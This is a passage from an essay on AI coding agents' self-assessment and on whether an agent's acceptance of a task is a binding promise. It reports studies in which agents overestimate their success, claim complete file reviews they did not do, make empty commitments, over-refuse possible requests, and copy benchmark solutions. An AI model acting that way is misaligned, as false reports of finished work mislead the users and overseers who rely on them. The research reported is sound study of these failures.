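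In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge inside models instead of asking them for estimates. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity or that of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could often predict one model's result by detecting whether the other would answer correctly.

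Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which two models had different results. For factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its results better than outside probes did, but closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. For mathematics, it gave no advantage. The researchers suggest that whether a model remembers a fact depends on the model, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem.

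They did not test coding, which requires both memory and reasoning. The coding agent might have private information about whether it remembers a payroll program's commands, but not about whether it can work out the program's logic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys a wider range of studies, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

One argument for making the programmer guarantee her skill was that she knew about her four late jobs and the firm did not. If another model can predict the coding agent's failures as well as the agent can, that argument is weaker when applied to the agent. The firm could then get its estimate from a model that isn't competing for the job.

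## How well AI agents judge what they can do

AI agents usually overestimate their chance of completing a difficult coding task, and they are often only slightly better than random guessing at predicting which tasks they will fail. The size of the error varies greatly with the model and the difficulty of the task. Many of the detailed figures come from 2024 and 2025 models that newer ones have replaced.

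### Estimates before short tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, on 1,140 short Python tasks. The oldest models dated from 2024, and the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete.

More capable models were not consistently better at judging what they could do. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve too. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several rivals. A firm can correct overconfidence but not poor discrimination, so the least overconfident model does not always give the most useful estimates of its own ability.

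### Choices that fit the odds but earn little

In the contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row and could gain or lose a dollar on each. The researchers built 512 runs, one for every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, drawing from 271 solvable tasks and 193 unsolvable ones. When considering each new offer, a model could see its earlier decisions, code and results.

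Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, as would one that declined them all. A model that knew exactly what it could do would earn 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over a run. In general, the average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model can act on its own probability estimates and still make no profit. Suppose it can choose from ten contracts, five of them solvable. It estimates a 90% chance of success on four of the solvable contracts and two of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on the other four. Both estimates are above the 50% threshold, so it accepts all ten, succeeds at five and breaks even. If it accepted only contracts with an estimate of at least 80%, it would take six, succeed at four and earn $2. The higher threshold would leave its estimates just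 as inflated and its AUROC at 0.70.

In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. The main change was that it accepted fewer contracts. It did not get better at telling which ones it could complete, and its stated odds of success fell only a little. In the same runs, GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and it earned roughly nothing throughout.

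The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to decline more often and earned much more as a result. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, despite being larger. No model lost its overconfidence entirely. After failing at about half the tasks they accepted, the models still predicted success more than half the time on average.

The instructions made this lesson unusually easy to learn. They directed the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. A client who asks for a working payroll doesn't give this advice. The models also got no feedback on the contracts they declined, so a model that became too cautious couldn't have found out.

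These results are a problem for the view that a delegate may accept any task if she states the odds and lets the delegator decide. After a few contracts, a firm working with Sonnet 3.5 would have done better to follow the model's decisions than to apply the 50% threshold to its stated odds.

### Estimates during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 repairs to real software from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Barkan and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Most of the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident.

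Over the first few steps, the Sonnet models did get better at telling which tasks they would complete, because their confidence rose quickly on those tasks. But it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and they eventually told the two groups apart less well than at the start. A firm deciding whether to let such an agent continue would do better to ask early than late how confident it is. Several Sonnet models improved again when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished repair.

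Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first action. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others, and some did worse. The researchers had expected training in reasoning to help a model notice when it was going wrong.

Better discrimination between success and failure late in a task is not always evidence of self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares agents' estimates with a rule that ranks early steps above late ones and uses no information about the agent. When estimates from every step are pooled, this rule could do as well as a genuine signal, because successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length, which a delegator could track without the agent's estimates.

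The choice of benchmark also matters. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. A model that remembers a fix will succeed more often on the benchmark than on a firm's private code. Its overconfidence on private code could therefore be worse than the experiment suggests, unless it also becomes less confident on unfamiliar code.

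### Three models on harder repairs

Kaddour and colleagues used harder repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. They gave 100 tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025 or soon after. All three models completed far fewer repairs than they had predicted.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
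|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A firm that ignored these estimates and wrote down 50% for every task would have had smaller errors, with a Brier score of 0.25. The models' scores ranged from 0.26, for Claude after it looked for bugs, to 0.77, for Gemini before it started work. The models also tended to be overconfident. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%.

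The estimates did little to separate successes from failures, as the AUROC figures show. The ranges in brackets are the researchers' 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

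All three models were slightly better at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't before the work than after it, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the agent and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. This explanation is tentative because none of the differences is statistically significant. The agreement between the models adds little evidence, since three independent results would point the same way by chance one time in four, and these models worked on the same tasks.

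Asking an agent to look for bugs sometimes led it to the real problem. In one repair, which failed, an agent had added a new identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue should fetch. A reviewer not told to look for bugs thought the change looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output, and put the chance at 25%.

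The instruction helped some models more than others, though. It lowered GPT's estimates by an average of 11 or 12 points whether the repair was good or bad, and a firm could get the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from the original estimates. It lowered Gemini's estimates by an average of 18 points for failed repairs and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops for failed repairs suggest a real gain in judgement, but they could be due to chance. The more thorough review also cost 52 cents per repair instead of 23.

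When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, confidence fell as it progressed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It dropped more on successful repairs (46 points) than on failed ones (38), so a firm that stopped work whenever Claude became doubtful would have lost many repairs that would have succeeded.

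This seems to contradict what Barkan and colleagues found with the Sonnet models. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished work to a second agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed.

A second opinion from another company's model offers only limited protection. Before the work, the three models agreed on 87% of the tasks about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The researchers also had GPT and Gemini each review 25 of their own repairs and 25 of the other's. GPT gave its own repairs an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT did complete more of the 100 tasks, so its higher rating of its own work may not be favouritism. Both models may have noticed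 a real difference in quality while greatly overrating all the repairs.

### Failures that may be the test's fault

Some of the repairs counted as failures may have been good. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated process with a final human check judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

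Some broken tasks have tests that require details not in the instructions, such as a particular way of writing the code. Others have instructions that omit a requirement or are misleading about the correct behaviour. A competent programmer given incomplete instructions would ask the client what they wanted, but an agent working through a benchmark has nobody to ask.

If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the models failed all 30 for that reason, GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes would come from 70 sound tasks, and its success rate would be 50% instead of 35%. Even under this assumption, which is the most favourable to the models, their estimates after the work were too high.

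| Model | Success on all tasks | Highest possible success on sound tasks | Average estimate on all tasks | Lowest possible average estimate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 50% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 31% | 77% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 39% | 61% | 44% |

The last column allows for a model being more confident about the broken tasks than about the sound ones. It assumes that every broken task received an estimate of 100%, which leaves the lowest possible average for the sound tasks. Even then, all three models were overconfident on the sound tasks. If 34 tasks were broken, as the engineers' figure suggests, Claude's gap would disappear under the same assumption, but this would require Claude to have been certain of success on exactly the tasks with faulty tests, which is hard to believe.

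The models probably passed some of the broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work can pass. The engineers thought this was the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark.

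Lenient tests inflate an agent's measured success rate, which makes the agent look less overconfident than it is. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of 100 tasks, describes one in which users should be able to register on a website without an email address. The tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. The post describes leniency as very common, but the auditor used the model Claude to analyse tests, so it is weaker evidence than a review by engineers.

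According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories. Passing a task this way does not show that an agent can write the solution itself.

Because pass rates have risen, the three models' results are limited evidence about current agents. A model that gave itself a 73% chance of passing and passed 80% of the tasks would be slightly underconfident. Without new estimates from the stronger models, these figures can't show whether those models judge themselves better or have just become good enough to justify the confidence that earlier models stated.

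### Easier tasks and underconfidence

On easier repairs, similar models were sometimes too cautious. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to estimate their chances of fixing the 93 software faults from the auctions in their study. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5-mini succeeded more often than they predicted, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close to correct on average.

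Two of the six models took part in both studies, and a third had a close relative in the other.

| Model | Easier repairs: estimate | Easier repairs: success | Harder repairs: estimate | Harder repairs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder repairs) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Success fell by around 50 points between the two sets, while Claude's average estimate fell by only about 13 and the other two models' average estimates rose. The models seem to have had a usual level of confidence that hardly changed with the difficulty of the work, so whether they looked overconfident or underconfident depended mostly on which tasks the researchers chose.

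The comparison is rough because the researchers asked for estimates in different ways. Kaddour and colleagues let the agents explore the code first. Fradkin and Krishnan showed the models a description of the fault and the commands that would test the repair. They took the success rates from separate runs in which the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work. If a model was not told it would have this help, some caution in its estimate was reasonable.

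The models were much worse at predicting how much work a repair would take. Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would use about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but used about 56,000. An agent can therefore correctly predict that it will finish a job and still give the delegator a badly wrong estimate of the work involved.

### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured newer models' estimates of their own success on two sets of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the strongest that anyone can download and run, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model attempted every task 32 times, which gives a more reliable success rate than a single attempt. Each estimate in the table is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

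| Model | Easier set: estimate | Easier set: success | Harder set: estimate | Harder set: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

All three models were overconfident, and the weakest was the most overconfident. Unlike in the previous table, the models' estimates fell almost as much as their success rates. Each model's overconfidence was therefore nearly the same on both sets, so a firm that had measured it on one set could have corrected the model's average estimate on the other.

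Correcting the average would not fix individual estimates. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated that they had an 88% chance of completing one task about website logins. GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Qwen3.5-9B was also poor at judging its own finished work. On another task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

Agents may also recognise that a task is impossible and still respond badly. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered ordinary tasks so that nobody could complete them as requested, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks (84%). It also formally declined for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26 of the 64 (41%). Under this strict standard, an agent that explained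 the problem but did not decline in the required way would fail.

Chen and colleagues then searched for instructions and supporting software that would make the same model decline more reliably. When they rewarded only correct refusals, its score on the tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94%. But in a separate customer-service test, software selected in the same way made the agent no better at declining new impossible requests, and the share of new possible requests it completed fell from 59% to 28%. When they selected software for completing possible requests as well as for correct refusals, the agent still completed 59%.

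AI agents can fail to report that they left work unfinished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to read in full. The models included some of the most capable of mid-2026, such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. In 68% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention that it had skipped files.

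Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The companies that make the models know about the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among its faults, and that Anthropic's assessments of its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion.

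### Promises that the agent has no means to keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to do so, because many chatbots run only when the user writes to them. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment. The agent lacks the means to keep it rather than the skill, and anyone who knows how the agent is set up can detect the problem as soon as the agent makes the promise.

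The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a software test finishes. They used five set-ups to test four small models that anyone can download, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on these requests. A reply failed if it made an empty commitment, claimed to have done something it had not, or promised something possible without using the tool that would make it happen.

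| What the agent had | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |

The 45.9% figure depends partly on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable ones. Replies given without tools failed about 52% of the time on template requests, 26% on requests from a collection of voice commands, and 12% on customer-support requests. These three figures also include replies in which the model played a customer-support agent. Requests to remember something for next time were especially likely to produce a false promise.

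Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the replies, so Tang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two people on a sample of 300. The model identified 92% of the failures that the people found, but the people judged 31% of the replies it marked as failures to be acceptable. After allowing for these false alarms, the researchers estimated that the failure rate with no tools was at least 31.5%.

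They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol itself. Without tools, it failed in only 4.4% of replies, and it usually told the user plainly that it couldn't do what they asked. This is a large improvement on the small models. However, GPT-6.1 Sol was judging its own replies, and people had checked its verdicts only on replies from the small models.

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of preventing failures in the small models. First, they told the model which things it could and couldn't do once a conversation was over. Second, they gave it explicit rules about when to use a tool and when to decline. Third, they checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows how each method changed the results, in percentage points.

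| Method | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give explicit rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts added almost no overhead and cut failures nearly in half when the agent had no tools. It did not help when the agent had a scheduler, because being told that it would stop running did not make the model schedule a reminder. The explicit rules led models to decline reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting worked best overall, though it raised over-refusal by 5 points when the agent had a memory.

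Rewriting the reply makes it honest but doesn't create the missing reminder, because the method changes the words after the model has finished using its tools. A user whose agent didn't use the scheduler learns that no reminder exists and has to arrange one, which is still better than finding out when the rent is late.

These failures are easier to prevent than overconfidence about skill, because the company that sets up an agent knows whether it has a scheduler, while nobody knows in advance exactly which payroll repairs it will complete. If the company doesn't tell the agent, the agent may accept a task that needs a scheduler without knowing whether it has one.

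### Compared with people

According to Barkan and colleagues, Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to predict how well they would do on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were usually about as accurate as people's, or more so. Many of the models were more overconfident after answering than before.

Trivia questions take seconds, but a payroll repair may take days. Barkan and colleagues did not test programmers on their own coding tasks because it would have cost too much. Students' predictions of when they would finish their academic work offer a rough comparison for longer tasks. The students were 74% sure of meeting their predictions and met 37% of them. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance that its finished repairs worked, and 35% did. But the students were predicting dates, while the model was judging whether its code worked.

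People and models also seem to learn from their records in a similar way. Connecting predictions with past work removed the students' optimism but didn't make their individual predictions more accurate. Similarly, Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts but got no better at telling which ones it could complete. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed models a summary of the models' past results, average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit in the simulated auctions did not rise.

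An average person may be too low a standard for an agent that takes on skilled work. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated but a small minority are very good at estimating probabilities. A firm can look for a programmer whose past estimates were reliable, and it can ask the agent's supplier for the same kind of record.

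## Where the comparison with human promising fails

Suppose the coding agent says "yes" on Monday, the firm turns the other contractor away, and on Friday the payroll still doesn't work. If the programmer had said "yes", the firm would know to take its complaint to her, and she would owe it an apology and perhaps money. The agent can write an apology too, but it is unclear whether it owes one, or whether anyone else has made the firm a promise.

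All four views of accepting a task assume a delegate who can owe things to others, form intentions, say no and learn from her own past, and who will still be there when the task is due. An AI agent may differ on each point, though some of the differences are smaller than they look.

### Whom the agent's "yes" binds

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Guido Löhr (2025) argues that an AI agent's promise often binds nobody. Promises create duties to particular people. If a man promises to mow his neighbour's lawn, the neighbour can hold him to it in a way that a passer-by cannot. When an agent writes "I promise" to a user, it seems incapable of owing her anything, and Löhr thinks the company behind it often doesn't owe her the promised act either. He calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

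Many philosophers try to close the gap by treating the agent as a proxy through which a person or company speaks. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) traces the idea to Philip Nickel, who describes a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for what the girl says. On this view, the firm should complain to the company that supplied the agent.

Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her the apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning after it is sold, with a warning in its manual that it may need a year to adapt to its owner. She tells it to switch on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it is released, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no fault in the program and cannot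 reconstruct why it failed. Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible for the broken promise and becomes liable only if the errors continue for so long that the product is defective.

This conclusion depends heavily on the manual's warning. An owner who has read that her assistant will make mistakes for a year already knows roughly how likely they are, so she has little reason to complain to anyone about one cold dinner. Without the warning, Amazon would have sold her an assistant that says "I promise" and given her no reason to doubt it. Companies are also responsible for much that they can't control in detail, as when a hospital is liable for a junior doctor's mistakes.

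Löhr could reply that paying for a mistake is different from having made a promise. That is true, but the remaining gap is narrower than the one he describes. A company may owe the firm compensation even if nobody promised the firm a working payroll.

Williams and Bayne object to the proxy view because in most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, no person or company has decided to say what the chatbot says. A police department that endorses in advance every traffic fine its system issues is an exception. They also discuss the idea that a proxy who can choose her own words makes her own claims about what the person she represents believes. If the agent can choose its words this freely, calling it a proxy doesn't settle whether it can make claims.

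The payroll case could fall on either side. A supplier that advertises that its agent will finish repairs by the customer's deadline has come close to endorsing the agent's "yes" in advance. But if the firm has connected a general-purpose model to its own servers, nobody outside the firm has said anything about its payroll.

### How a tribunal assigned responsibility

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot that misinformed a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking,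 and was still emailing the airline about it in February.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

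Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, not as a broken promise. Negligent misrepresentation has five elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and Moffatt lost money as a result. None of these requires the chatbot to have intended or understood anything.

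The airline owed this duty to Moffatt in particular, as its customer. This legal duty was therefore personal in much the same sense as the duties that Löhr says speech creates, which he contrasts with the impersonal responsibility that law and morality often involve. The remedy also resembled what a promisee might receive. Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare for the same flights. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

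The *Moffatt* decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley's message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The airline chatbot case also differs from delegated work. The chatbot misstated a policy that the airline had written, so the airline could have checked the answer against its own rules. When an agent promises to repair a payroll by Friday, no existing record shows whether it will succeed.

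### Whether the agent performs a speech act

Some philosophers deny that a language model can promise or assert anything. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues as follows:

1. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. (Here he draws on the work of Judea Pearl.)
2. Theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and want, is an understanding of causes.
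3. So language models lack theory of mind.
4. Performing a speech act requires an intention to affect a hearer by getting her to recognise that very intention, and nobody can form such an intention without theory of mind.
5. So language models cannot perform speech acts.

Language models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind. Tiehen replies that they do so by a different mechanism from the one people use. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues give this reply some support in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They note that the usual tests don't check for a causal model of mental states and behaviour, and developed an evaluation that does. However, their conclusion is only about GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced.

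The first step is hard to accept as a general claim about agents. A coding agent changes a line, runs a test and sees what happens, which is a standard way to learn about causes. This doesn't show that the agent understands minds, but Tiehen would need a more specific reason to think it can't. The fourth step may also require too much. Williams and Bayne observe that even adults often talk without reasoning about each other's mental states in such detail.

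*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the more extreme position that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion, so a model without intentions produces words without meaning. Williams and Bayne mention ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand. If the ants traced "yes", that would be no reason to turn a contractor away. But if working code nearly always follows the coding agent's "yes", the firm can sensibly treat the "yes" as good evidence and act on it, whatever the word means and even if it isn't a speech act.

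Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They think that chatbots, like toddlers, make "proto-assertions", which have only some features of assertion or have them only in part. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be telling her parents something, although she may have a confused idea of what a zoo is and little grasp of what other people know. Chatbots, in their view, have a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses. They can defend their claims and withdraw them when someone shows they are wrong. Researchers also found internal states in two models that tracked whether a statement was true, and made the models treat false statements as true by altering those states.

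Chatbots also fall short because they seem to have nothing to lose. Some philosophers hold that a speaker can assert something only if losing credibility would be bad for her. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to criticism, but a bad reputation doesn't hurt it. Williams and Bayne count having nothing to lose as one of several ways chatbots are only partly like human speakers.

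They discuss assertion, and it is less clear that promising comes in degrees. A four-year-old who promises to tidy her room may half understand her promise, and her parents may gently hold her to it as practice. But they wouldn't cancel the removal company because she had promised to pack up the house. If the coding agent's "yes" is a "proto-promise" of this kind, the firm may have some reason to criticise the agent when it fails. But the firm still needs either good evidence that the agent will succeed or a fully responsible person or company behind the agent before it can plan its week around the repair.

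### Whether a promise needs an intention behind it

People have to keep even promises that they never meant to keep. If a promise can bind someone without the intention it expresses, perhaps it can bind an agent that has no intentions at all. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, offers an explanation of promising that seems to allow this:

1. Someone who promises to do something expresses a resolution to do it, on condition that the other person accepts. (A resolution is an intention firm enough to withstand temptation and better offers.)
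2. Such a resolution commits the person who has it to acting.
3. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that go with it, whether or not she is really in that state.
4. So a promisor is committed to acting, whether or not she has resolved to.

She supports the third step with examples of other speech acts. A student who apologises for using his phone in class still commits himself to putting it away in future, even if he apologises only to protect his grade. She also argues from fairness that hearers must generally be able to take what people say at face value, because they can't read minds. The firm can't read the agent's mind either, if the agent has one. Taken alone, the third step would therefore seem to bind the agent.

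But Liberman also holds that nobody can make a promise without recognising that she is making one. She needs this requirement to explain why a client makes no promise when she tells a personal trainer that she has resolved to train five times a week if the trainer will work with her, and the trainer agrees. On this view, the agent promised the firm a working payroll only if it recognised that it was promising. Tiehen would presumably deny that it can recognise this, while Williams and Bayne might allow it a partial understanding.

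The second step raises a further difficulty, because Liberman explains the force of resolutions by what they do for people with long-term plans. She describes someone who eats pizza for lunch every day, resolves to try Thai food, and then undermines his own goal by going back to the pizzeria because the menu is familiar. An agent that handles one conversation and then stops may have no long-term goals to undermine. The student who apologised insincerely could have felt regret, and he knows what acting on regret involves. It takes another argument to show that the theory also covers a speaker that could never have the state of mind it expresses.

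Fairness to hearers alone is not enough to defend the agent's promise, because fairness to the firm requires only that someone take responsibility for what the agent says. The company that supplied the agent can do that better than the agent can.

Even if the theory applied to the agent, it would explain only a weak obligation. Liberman's example is an airline passenger who promises the stranger in the next seat to write a bad review that the stranger will never look for and the airline will ignore. The promise to repair a payroll matters mostly because the firm relies on it and its staff need their wages.

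### Whether a system trained to comply can accept a task

Searle and Vanderveken hold that one can accept only what one could also refuse. If they are right, a coding agent may be more like a private under orders than a contractor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), Google DeepMind's proposal for how people and AI agents should delegate work to one another, draws on two ideas from research on human organisations that help explain why an agent might not refuse.

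The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues write that in current AI systems, safety training and system instructions define this zone, and a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. Such a model would therefore accept a legal and harmless payroll repair even if it was much too difficult for the model to complete.

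An "authority gradient" is a difference in rank, ability or experience large enough to hinder communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since applied it to medicine. A senior doctor may give vague instructions because she assumes that a junior knows more than he does, and the junior may be afraid to say that he doesn't understand. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be reluctant to question or reject a request because they tend to flatter people and follow instructions, rather than because they are afraid.

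An agent that never refuses gives the firm no new information by saying "yes". Suppose it would complete six of ten jobs. If it accepts all ten, each has a 60% chance of success, which the firm could have learned from the agent's record. If it declines two of the four jobs it would fail, it completes six of the eight it accepts, so an accepted job has a 75% chance of success.

Trained agents can still refuse tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts, and GPT-5.5 declined some impossible tasks. Nurses also learn in training which procedures to leave to a doctor, which makes their "yes" more useful. The firm gains the same benefit if the agent says "no" to repairs it can't do, even though its developers trained it to do so.

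This makes the agent's "yes" informative but doesn't make it a promise. On David Owens's theory, a promisor gives the promisee authority over what she does. The programmer was free to spend the week on other work until she gave the firm that authority. If the agent would have followed the firm's instructions anyway, its "yes" gives the firm no new authority. The agent isn't acting under duress either. A programmer might be if her boss threatened to dismiss her for refusing, but she would have reasons of her own to refuse, which the agent may lack.

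Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that notice when a permitted request is too ambiguous to carry out safely, and then question the delegator or ask a person to check. They consider this especially important when agents delegate to other agents. If the firm's agent passes the payroll job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the firm may be told "yes" even though no agent has considered whether it can do the job.

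### Who should know the agent's record

The programmer can judge herself by ten past jobs, but researchers can have an agent attempt a thousand similar repairs. If it completed 600 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 57% to 63%, much narrower than the programmer's. Unlike a human, the agent could also attempt the actual repair 20 times, on a copy of the firm's payroll system, before the supplier decided whether to accept the job.

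Unless someone shows the agent its record, it may start each job without knowing how earlier ones went. If the programmer should guarantee her skill because she knows her own record, then the duty to know an agent's ability belongs mainly to the companies that can test it and keep the results.

More than one company may be involved. The developer, which trained the model, can measure how often it completes repairs in general. The deployer, which sets the agent up for customers, knows what tools the agent has and can record how customers' jobs turn out. The firm may know that its payroll code is unusually old. Each should gather the information it can get most easily and share it with the others. A firm that sets up the agent itself is also the deployer, and should test the agent as it would a new employee.

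The Air Canada decision gives some support for placing a duty on the deployer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal required the airline to take reasonable care that its chatbot's statements were accurate. Air Canada was also in the best position to show what the reduced fare would have been, and when it offered no figure, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's. A court that reasoned the same way might draw conclusions against a supplier that had measured its agent's success rate but did not disclose it.

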